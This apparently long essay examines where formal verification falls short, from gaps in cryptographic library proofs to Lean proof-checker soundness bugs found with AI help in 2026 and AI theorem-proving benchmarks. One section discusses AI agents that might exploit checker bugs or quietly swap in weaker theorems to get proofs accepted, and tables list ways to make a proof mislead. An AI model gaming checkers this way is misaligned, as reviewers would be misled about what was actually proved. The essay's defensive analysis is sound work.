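If the proofs are never fully checked, "verified" describes only what the developers intended to prove. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides strongly with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs. It also reports that the build checked none of the proofs for the version that uses the vector instructions of 64-bit Arm processors, which most phones have.

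### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan's article, published a week after the first findings, is Cryspen's main reply. He argues that verified libraries always contain unverified parts, which need testing and review like any other code. He writes that Cryspen documents what it has proved for each part of libcrux, and that the library is still in pre-release, with version numbers below 0.1. He admits that he introduced the Arm bug himself, in code that his test machines never ran.

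These points are a reasonable answer to the nine findings in unproved code, if those findings are meant as criticism of formal verification. A proof about an encryption routine doesn't cover a wrapper that throws away the routine's error message. The pre-release label is a weaker defence, because Signal was already using libcrux's ML-KEM code and hpke-rs. Bhargavan's article doesn't mention hpke-rs, which contained two of the most serious bugs.

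Cryspen's documentation for the serialization module listed as proved something that the build had skipped, so the claim that Cryspen documented the scope of verification is false for that module. Bhargavan also writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. If Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, modules on the admitted list passed this check without a proof.

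Bhargavan also stated that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. That depends on whether "code" includes the specification and proofs. On the day he published the statement, Symbolic Software announced the three ML-KEM errors, which were in the specification and proofs that justified calling the code verified. None of them made the Rust code return a wrong result.

A separate experiment is evidence that the ML-KEM code itself was correct. *Cross-checking post-quantum KEM part 2* (2026) describes feeding the same inputs to five implementations and comparing the outputs. About 181 million calls produced no disagreement, and libcrux's results matched those of two independently written libraries. Such a test can reveal errors that make libraries disagree, but it cannot show whether a proof is complete.

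The two sides also fought over disclosure. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen closed Kobeissi's four proposed fixes, blocked his account and then applied the fixes without crediting him. But Cryspen's own advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), names him as the first to report two of the problems. Bhargavan later conceded to The Register, a technology news site, that "we did not do great with these advisories," as quoted by flyingpenguin. According to the same post, Cryspen submitted advisories to the Rust ecosystem's vulnerability database in March with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

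Several of the libcrux bugs received a public vulnerability record in August. Lutra Security's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10. That score comes entirely from the risk of a crash, and the record lists no effect on confidentiality or integrity.

In April, Kobeissi had already examined hax in *Verification Facade* (2026), which describes five Rust programs whose F* translations omit or misrepresent a security problem in the original code. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax's 35 translation phases without a warning. Kobeissi wrote them to demonstrate what hax can miss, so they aren't evidence of further bugs in libcrux, but they do show that hax is part of libcrux's trusted computing base.

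### The comparison with Amazon's library

Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, also combines proved and unproved code. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston, Breese and colleagues proved that the existing C and assembly code for two of the library's routines, AES-256-GCM encryption and the SHA-384 hash function, never misuses memory and always matches its specification. They did not rewrite the code to make the proof easier. It is identical to the code in Google's BoringSSL and close to that in OpenSSL.

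The proofs use SAW, a tool that executes a routine on symbols instead of concrete numbers to produce a formula for the output in terms of the input. SAW derives a second formula from the specification and uses a solver to check whether the two always agree. The solver can confirm that they do, find that they don't, or run out of time. This works well for cryptography because each routine is short and precisely defined, but success there doesn't show that a method would work on an operating-system kernel.

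By 2023, the proved routines also included SHA-512 and operations on one elliptic curve, according to *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* (2023), slides from Galois, the company that develops SAW. The library's README, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, lists the operations covered and states that the proofs apply only to some algorithms and only on certain platforms. Boston and colleagues also state that they prove nothing about side channels or the security of the algorithms themselves.

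Kobeissi found the same five types of failure at the verification boundary in both projects. He attributes the difference between the projects to how they manage these failures: whether they document assumptions systematically, run the proofs automatically and communicate the scope clearly. These practices take little work compared with writing the proofs. A build that fails when a module marked "proved" appears on the admitted list would have caught the contradiction in libcrux.

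### WPA2: a proved handshake without a key-installation step

Some failures come from the design that a program implements. WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, starts each connection with an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack that lets someone within radio range decrypt traffic anyway:

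1. After the third message, the device installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The device, unaware of this, starts to send encrypted data.
3. Having received no reply, the access point sends the third message again, as the standard prescribes.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its counter to zero.
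5. The next packets repeat counter values that the device has already used with this key.

WPA2 generates a stream of bits from the key and the counter, and encrypts a packet by adding this stream to it bit by bit. Two packets with the same counter use the same stream. Adding the encrypted packets cancels the stream and leaves the sum of the original packets, so an attacker who knows what one contains can read the other.

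The attack doesn't contradict the proof by He and colleagues, because the key stays secret and both sides are who they claim to be. The proof's model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not how they install it, so the theorem could not rule out installing it twice.

A proof that a device's software follows the standard exactly would not have prevented the attack, because the standard itself allowed it. Windows and iOS resisted this version only because they departed from the standard by ignoring the repeated message. To fix the flaw, a device keeps its counter when it receives a key it is already using. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked analysis of WPA2 that includes key installation and proves that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

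### Raft: a sound design and faulty programs

Programs that implement Raft have had bugs even though the algorithm's design is correct. The algorithm has a formal specification in the language TLA+ and a machine-checked proof from the Verdi project. Most companies use implementations from outside that project, which programmers write from the published description. TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, found bugs in every such implementation they tested, and they name HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

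Their test sent random commands to three servers while the platform delayed and interrupted network traffic. After each command, a server computed a hash of everything it had applied so far. If two servers had different hashes after the same number of commands, they had applied different commands. The network disruptions were enough to make servers diverge.

Padhye explains the most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft, which underlies widely used tools for running data centres. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and the leader stamps every log entry with the current term. Suppose that servers A, B and C are in this situation:

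1. A stands for election in term 5, but C's vote for A is delayed on the network.
2. B stands in term 6, receives C's vote and becomes the leader.
3. C's old vote now reaches A, which wrongly concludes that it is the current leader, in term 5. Raft tolerates this, since the other servers will reject entries from an outdated term.
4. A client sends A the command X. While A is preparing a log entry for X, a routine message from B arrives. A second thread on A handles it and changes the current term to 6.
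5. A stamps X with term 6 and sends it out. B has stamped another command, Y, with the same term and position.

Raft relies on the rule that two log entries with the same term and position are identical. If two such entries contain different commands, X and Y, some servers can apply X while others apply Y, and nothing in the protocol detects the difference.

The published design assumes that a server finishes handling one message before starting the next. HashiCorp's programmers made routine messages from the leader an exception and handled them on a second thread, probably so that a busy server would not miss them and call an unnecessary election. A proof about the code would have had to account for that thread, which is absent from the proof about the design.

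The two other bugs in HashiCorp Raft could block progress. One was in an extension for handing leadership to another server, and the other was in sending a snapshot to a server that has fallen behind. The TLA+ specification covers neither feature. For the snapshot, the programmers had also not followed the original paper's instruction to discard the old log.

Antithesis profits from the conclusion that proofs need testing too, but its examples are detailed enough for others to check. Nobody had verified the programs in those examples, so they provide little evidence about verified code. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in Verdi's Raft, whose proof covers the code that handles each message.

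The Project Everest Team also worked out a detailed pen-and-paper proof for the design of the handshake in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, but never finished transferring it to their implementation. Its members attribute this partly to the shifting priorities of a large team. AI may make this final step practical. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written proofs that connect Signal's security guarantees to its machine code.

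### Side channels

Even a program that matches a sound design can reveal secrets through a side channel, a measurable effect such as running time. In late 2023, cryptographers found a timing leak, which they named KyberSlash, in the reference code for Kyber, the algorithm on which ML-KEM is based. The code divided secret numbers by 3,329 during compression. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on the number being divided, so an attacker who timed many operations could work out the key. A proof of functional correctness would have succeeded despite the leak, because every division gave the right answer.

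HACL*'s developers guard against such leaks with a separate type for secret numbers. F* rejects any program that divides a secret number, uses it to choose between branches or uses it as an array index. But an optimising compiler can reintroduce a branch that the source code avoided. Bhargavan says that libcrux has this problem and that Cryspen doesn't prove the compiled program free of side channels. Proofs about machine code can avoid this problem. The assembly parts of mlkem-native, the ML-KEM implementation in Amazon's library, have proofs that their running time doesn't depend on secrets.

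The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit the processor. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing the instructions that follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. Suppose a program supplies a position in a table, and the kernel checks that the position is below 16 before reading the entry. If an attacker supplies 5,000, the processor may read whatever is stored at that position before the check completes, then use that value to choose the next address to load. The attacker later measures which address loads quickly and infers the secret value.

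seL4's proofs don't account for the speculative read that Spectre exploits. They model a processor that executes instructions one after another and has no cache contents that a program could measure. The theorem that seL4's code matches its specification therefore remained true when the attack was disclosed in 2018, as did the confidentiality theorem, which excludes timing. Neither theorem protected against Spectre, which affects many Arm processors as well as Intel's.

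Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, where it let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory directly. seL4 has no confidentiality proof for Intel processors, so the attack did not contradict any published theorem about the kernel, but it still exposed users who relied on seL4's reputation for isolation. seL4's developers added an option that hides most of the kernel's memory while a program is running.

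In 2019, Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed time protection, a more general defence for seL4. The kernel divides the cache between programs that must not communicate and clears other shared processor state whenever it switches between them. Some processors gave the kernel no reliable way to clear all of that state. A proof of time protection therefore has to assume that the hardware provides an operation that reliably clears it.

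### When the cryptography itself fails

A formally verified cryptographic routine computes the function in its specification, but whether that function keeps anything secret usually depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

SIKE, a method for exchanging keys, had been expected to reach the fourth round of the post-quantum cryptography competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on the mathematical problem underlying SIKE. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* reports that Castryck and Decru's program could break the weakest proposed version in an hour on a single processor core, and the strongest in less than a day. The designers' specification now opens with a warning not to use SIKE. The attack would have worked just as well against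 a perfectly verified implementation, because it exploits the function that the proof guarantees the code computes.

AI systems now find such weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. The AES result speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so checking it requires a proof. A proof in Lean can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

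On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their unreleased models had separately shown some cryptographic algorithms used on the internet to be weaker than experts believed. The algorithms had these mathematical flaws from the start, and no later change to the software introduced them. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

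Neither company named the algorithms. The US government confirmed the discoveries on 2 December but hasn't named the algorithms either (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which verified implementations run an algorithm that is less secure than their users believe. Because the flaw is in the algorithms themselves, proving that code matches its specification could not have revealed it, and fixing it requires changing the algorithms.

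The remedy is to replace the algorithms, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. This makes part of the existing verification work obsolete. HACL*'s proofs about elliptic curves will remain valid, but users will need verified code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead. That code is much newer, and libcrux's specifications for both algorithms contained errors as recently as February 2026.

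## Failures of proof checkers and proofs that only appear complete

Even a full check of libcrux's proofs would have been only as reliable as the proof checker. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found a series of bugs that let Lean accept false theorems. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, two of which come with proofs of their own. Additional checkers help when one checker is faulty, but they can't detect when a valid proof proves the wrong statement.

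### Why a proof checker is small

When a person or an AI system proves a theorem in Lean, the result is a proof term, which spells out every step in Lean's basic logic. Only the proof checker, called the kernel, has to be correct, because it rejects any invalid term that the rest of Lean produces. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the term to a certificate in cryptography, which an untrusted party produces and a small trusted program checks.

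A bug in the checker is more serious, because one false theorem can be used to prove any statement. Suppose the checker accepts both a statement P and its negation. Let Q be any other statement, such as "2 + 2 = 5" or "this program is correct". From P, it follows that "P or Q" is true, and since P is also false, Q must be true. Lean has a built-in statement called False, which should have no proof, and researchers usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving it.

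Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used such a bug to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. His file disguised −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, which can't be negative. Lean then accepted both that this number was not at most 2^63 − 1 and that it was not greater than 2^63 − 1, and the theorem followed from the contradiction.

### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

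The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete Lean disproof, produced with AI assistance. Lean's checker accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

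De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. It is nested if the data sits inside another structure, as in a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The checker failed as follows:

1. To handle a nested type, the checker generated a simpler auxiliary type.
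2. The outer structure can have a phantom parameter, which none of its data mentions. The auxiliary type left this parameter out.
3. The checker therefore never examined what the author had supplied for the parameter.
4. An author could supply a meaningless expression there and use it to derive False.

Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the parameter first. The exploit needs a metaprogram, which runs while Lean processes a file and can pass a definition straight to the checker. De Moura rejects suggestions to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the checker has to catch bad definitions by itself.

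nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof used an expression that this second bug let through. Its developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The fake disproof was one of eight ways to prove a false theorem that Lean's developers fixed between 22 July and 14 September. The release notes from Lean (2026) for version 4.32.1 cover the first, and Lean's notes for 4.33.0 and Lean's notes for 4.34.0 list the others:

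| Fault | Found by | Second check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Rechecking the exported proof in a separate process |
| Phantom parameters went unchecked | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| A mistake in the module system | Daniel Selsam, with an OpenAI model | Rechecking the exported proof |
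| User-chosen names could clash with the checker's internal names | Selsam | Rechecking the exported proof |
| The checker did not recognise some types as propositions | Selsam | nanoda |
| The answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Selsam | nanoda |
| A test for propositions returned "no" when it should have reported an error | Selsam | Probably lean4lean, another checker; nanoda had the same fault |
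| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Selsam works at OpenAI, which lent Lean's developers a model specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura published a second postmortem about the wider bug hunt on 24 August. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits for the comparison bug.

The overflow shows that a checker also depends on the software underneath it. Lean counts the references to each object to determine when to free its memory. Forcing this 32-bit counter past its limit could make Lean free memory that was still in use, and an attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of available memory. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the checker, in a function that extracts part of a string. This bug made Lean mark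 a nonsensical proof as correct.

All eight bugs in the table require input built deliberately to trigger them, so they matter when people check proofs from an untrusted source, and much less when a team checks its own work. None of these accounts identifies a genuine proof that depended on one of the bugs.

### Would an AI agent cheat in this way?

An agent that has to produce a proof might look for a bug in the checker if that is easier. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean unless someone asked it to, and he dismisses the apparent examples as publicity stunts. De Moura is more concerned about the future, writing "This is going to keep happening" in a remark reproduced by Openwall (2026).

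*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* describes a $256 bet between two practitioners, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result passes Lean's strictest standard check and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced users. He expects this because AI companies train models by rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, which also rewards them for finding a bug in Lean. He says some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have surfaced this way during training, though he has no evidence.

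Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks experts would notice quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if someone writes the bad definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code. According to the same post, everyone who reviewed that proof could tell it was cheating, and so could Claude. But Kumar had published it as part of his company's launch, so it doesn't show how hard a carefully hidden exploit would be to find.

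### Other proof assistants

Eight bugs in two months is far above the usual rate. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who were verifying a checker for Rocq, reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in that system. Breitner says very few had turned up in Lean before 2026, and that the recent spike affected other proof assistants too. Much of the increase must come from more intensive searching, since many of these bugs existed before the search began.

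Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's design is also to blame. Paulson created Isabelle, which constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms outside the proof checker. A mistake in that construction makes a proof fail, but it can't make the checker accept a falsehood. Lean and Rocq build these features into their checkers. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, though few, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He gives no counts, and nobody has reported searching Isabelle as intensively as OpenAI searched Lean.

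Paulson also doubts that independent checkers help, because he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the official checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda rejected every exploit in OpenAI's first batch. This weakens Paulson's point but doesn't quite refute it, because the bugs were found by an AI search, not by a disagreement between checkers. In the next batch, one exploit got past both nanoda and the official checker.

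### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October 2026, Lean 4.35.0 made independent rechecking part of the standard installation. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the `lake check` command, which exports a finished development and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down copy of the official checker. A stricter mode also runs four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official checker that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

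Using more proof checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Mario Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean in Lean and closely followed the official checker's design so that people can eventually verify that design. Because of this similarity, lean4lean had the same phantom-parameter bug as the official checker. *Lean4Lean* reports that lean4lean runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker.

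Con-leche is the first Lean checker with a completed proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each term of that type as a member of the set. False corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. This rules out programming mistakes that would let the checker accept a proof of False, and it also answers the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might contradict each other.

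The consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. Lean's official checker checked the proof, so the result also depends on that checker being correct. This is somewhat circular, but triggering the known bugs takes deliberately constructed input, so a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one.

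In his first attempt, on 30 July, Breitner asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Verifying the checker once makes that bookkeeping unnecessary on later runs. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

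By mid-October, con-leche was part of Lean, less than three months after those first experiments. The lean4lean verification had taken years and was still unfinished. The two efforts are not directly comparable, because con-leche's proof follows a model of Lean's logic that Carneiro had already worked out. Even so, the speed suggests that AI can make it practical to verify the tools themselves.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, protects against faults in the software that con-leche runs on, because a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm.

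| Check | Problem it removes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Official checker, run again on the exported proof | Metaprograms that tamper with Lean while it runs | The official checker's code |
| nanoda and lean4lean | Bugs that only one checker has | That no proof exploits bugs in all of them |
| con-leche | Programming mistakes in the checker, contradictions in Lean's logic | Set theory, Lean's compiler and runtime |
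| con-ron | Faults in Lean's compiler and runtime | Rust's compiler, Aeneas, the hardware |

When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

### Developments of tens of millions of lines

AI systems now produce proofs so long that running several checkers is difficult. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and a proof of the Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has more than 50 million. De Moura says people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

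If checking time grew in proportion to length, con-leche would need about 33 minutes for 50 million lines and 11 hours for a billion. That would be tolerable for a single check, but external checkers currently start over after even a small edit. Memory is a problem too. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary computer quickly ran out of memory when compiling Anthropic's proof. The proof compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

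De Moura's team is working on a more compact export format and on checkers that process only what has changed. Until those exist, the largest proofs will probably get fewer independent checks than small ones, even though the largest have more places to hide an exploit.

### Proofs that mislead without a bug

The Xena guide gives four questions to ask about an AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the claim? Does the code compile? Which axioms does the proof use? Does a second checker accept it? Most of the ways to mislead a reader need only a few lines of code:

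| Flaw | Tiny example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed theorem | "2 + 2 = 5", in a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the types in the statement |
| Misleading definition | "1 + 0 = 0", after a line that makes + mean multiplication | Reading the definitions |
| Contradictory assumption | "2 + 2 = 5", assuming that 1 = 2 | Reading everything the statement assumes |
| Hidden axiom | An axiom that 2 + 2 = 5, then a theorem that cites it | Listing the axioms |
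| Admitted proof | "2 + 2 = 5", with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof | Listing the axioms, or reading the build warnings |
| Checking switched off | "2 + 2 = 5", with a debugging option that skips the checker | Rechecking the stored proof |

The example with multiplication comes from Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*. It passes the build, the recheck and the axiom listing, and even Lean's printout of the theorem shows "1 + 0 = 0". In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested similar files for most of the other flaws, and they all compiled. Lean's own rechecker accepted the hidden axiom and the admitted proof because neither breaks a rule of the logic, but nanoda rejected both because Sonny had given it a list of permitted axioms.

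Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three standard axioms, and any other axiom listed for a proof needs an explanation. The list can change between Lean versions even when the written proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the newer version finds a different proof of a routine fact. A project should therefore check that the list contains only permitted axioms, without requiring an exact match.

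A tool called comparator automates several of these checks. Someone first writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, without a proof. According to Lean's manual, comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and rechecks it outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the submission proves the theorem in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms. This catches an agent that has quietly replaced the theorem with an easier one, a habit that *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes as particularly insidious. However, comparator can't check whether the trusted file states the right theorem.

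A mistake that makes a theorem too strong usually gets noticed. The Xena guide gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but any attempt to prove it will fail. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is easier to miss because the theorem can still be proved. OpenAI's collection of mathematics papers from October 2026 includes 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI did not claim that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

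Reading a statement can also be a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. The Xena guide says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. The guide calls the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof rules out definitions that leave out a group, since the theorem would then be false and nobody could prove it, but it doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally covers too many groups, which would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

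A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the paper that accompanies it. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such a mismatch is a loss for mathematicians, who want to understand the written argument. It matters less for software, where users need the program to meet its specification and rarely care how this is proved.

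### How much this matters for software

Bugs in proof checkers have so far done much less harm than bugs in shims and specifications. None of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, and none of the findings in libcrux and hpke-rs, involved a checker accepting an invalid proof. A soundness bug causes harm only if it hides a mistake in the program, and an honest author is unlikely to run into both at once. An agent that searches for any proof the checker will accept could exploit a soundness bug to get an incorrect program accepted, so the risk grows as people review fewer AI-written proofs.

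Misleading statements, and skipped proofs such as those in libcrux, are a more immediate concern. When Artificial Wasteland applied the Xena questions to its own 26 Lean files, six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on its web pages overstated what the files proved. Automated builds can check for admitted proofs and extra axioms with almost no effort, but finding a weak specification still takes an expert's time.

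Lean's new checkers don't help with programs verified in Dafny, Verus or F*, because these tools normally produce no complete proof term for a second program to check. A team that uses one of them to verify AI-written code must therefore trust much more software than a team using Lean, and that software has not had a comparable public bug hunt.

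## Controlled experiments: how much of the proof work AI can do

Most experiments on AI-written proofs start from a project that people have already verified. The researchers delete the proof of a lemma but keep its statement and the definitions and other lemmas it relies on. A model then writes a new proof, which the proof checker accepts or rejects. No person has to judge the proofs, so researchers can repeat the test on thousands of lemmas. The model also has an advantage that people doing new work lack, because someone has already proved every statement it receives.

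### Attempt, error message, retry

Suppose a model has to prove that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. It splits the conclusion into two goals, Q and P, and then mistakenly uses the assumption P to prove Q. The checker stops at that step. A program around the model sends the model the line number, the error message and the unproved goal. The model corrects the step and submits the proof again.

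*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this loop helps on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Without feedback, 20 independent attempts solved only about 5% of a sample of 100 problems, and the choice of model made little difference. The paper's agent, AxProverBase, reads each error message, keeps notes on what went wrong and can search Lean's library. With up to 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7% of the full set. Most of the improvement came from the error messages.

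Few early systems gave the model this much freedom. Many asked it only for the next proof step and left the rest to a search procedure that the researchers had designed. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list results for Rocq, including these:

| System | Year | Source of the theorems | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | CoqGym, a collection of Rocq projects | 13,137 | 12.2% |
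| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | CompCert | 501 | 19.4% |
| PALM | 2024 | CoqGym | 10,842 | 40.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | CompCert | 118 | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | CoqStoq, a similar collection | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| Cobblestone | 2026 | CoqGym | 100 | 48% |

The highest rates come from the smallest test sets, so the table doesn't reliably show which system was best. Almost all of these theorems concern data types or single-threaded programs.

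### Two studies of seL4

Before 2026, the best published result on seL4 came from GPT-4, which proved 27% of a sample of 340 theorems. Two studies from early 2026 did much better with small models that a company could run on its own machines.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 proof steps from seL4, each with an explanation of what it achieved. They tested the model, AutoReal-Prover, on 660 theorems held out of the training data. These came from files that the seL4 project designates as important, with at least one file from each of its ten proof categories. The model proved 341 of the theorems, or 51.67%. Among the larger categories, it did worst on the proofs connecting the design to the C code, proving 13 of 46.

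That result allows up to 256 attempts per theorem, although five attempts were enough for 37%. The model also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Finding these is a large part of the work in seL4's huge proof base. The successful proofs were also short, at about two steps each (670 in total).

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that builds proofs one step at a time. At each point, a small model suggests 128 next steps and Isabelle tries them. The system repairs some of the steps Isabelle rejects, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with the closest real one. It also discards any step that leads to a goal with a counterexample. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates of goals already reached, and just over half of the rest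 led to false goals. If the search fails, Isabelle's automatic tool Sledgehammer tries to finish the most promising attempts.

This system proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of the still-valid theorems in its test sets, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. On parts of seL4 absent from the training data, the system proved about 70%.

The 77.6% success rate overstates how much work the system could save. The human proofs of the theorems it solved make up only 36.2% of the lines in the test sets. It solved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and these longer proofs take up most of an expert's time.

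The two success rates are not comparable because the test sets and the help given to the models differed. Studies also define success differently. *PROMISE* (2026), which uses another 223 seL4 theorems, counts a proof as successful only if the whole file containing it still builds afterwards, which is closer to what a maintainer needs.

### Aria and the Iris lemmas

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues reported that their system, Aria, proved every lemma. Aria gives each lemma to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads the source file, chooses its own approach without a special procedure for finding proofs, and writes a complete proof. If the checker rejects the proof, the agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation, which still contains its failed attempts.

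The main test used Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and may share memory. Iris is a separation logic, so a proof about one region of memory doesn't have to cover the others. Shared data is harder to reason about because the proof has to cover every order in which threads might use it. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove.

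Aria attempted every lemma that had a completed proof in the four core modules of Iris. It also attempted three smaller sets: Iris-based proofs about Rust's standard libraries, a library called reglang about regular languages, and part of an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean.

| Test set | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries | Mean model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
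| Iris core | 4,257 | All | 79.2% | 28 | 321 seconds |
| Rust libraries | 217 | All | 73% | 13 | 706 seconds |
| reglang | 318 | All | 75.5% | 6 | – |
| Iris in Lean | 72 | All | 90.3% | 1 | 97 seconds |

The Iris core took about 380 hours (16 days) of model time, and no expert intervened. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

A few cases were much harder than the averages suggest. One Iris lemma took 4.7 hours. A reglang lemma about a type of automaton took 5.8 hours but only four retries, so the number of retries is a poor measure of difficulty.

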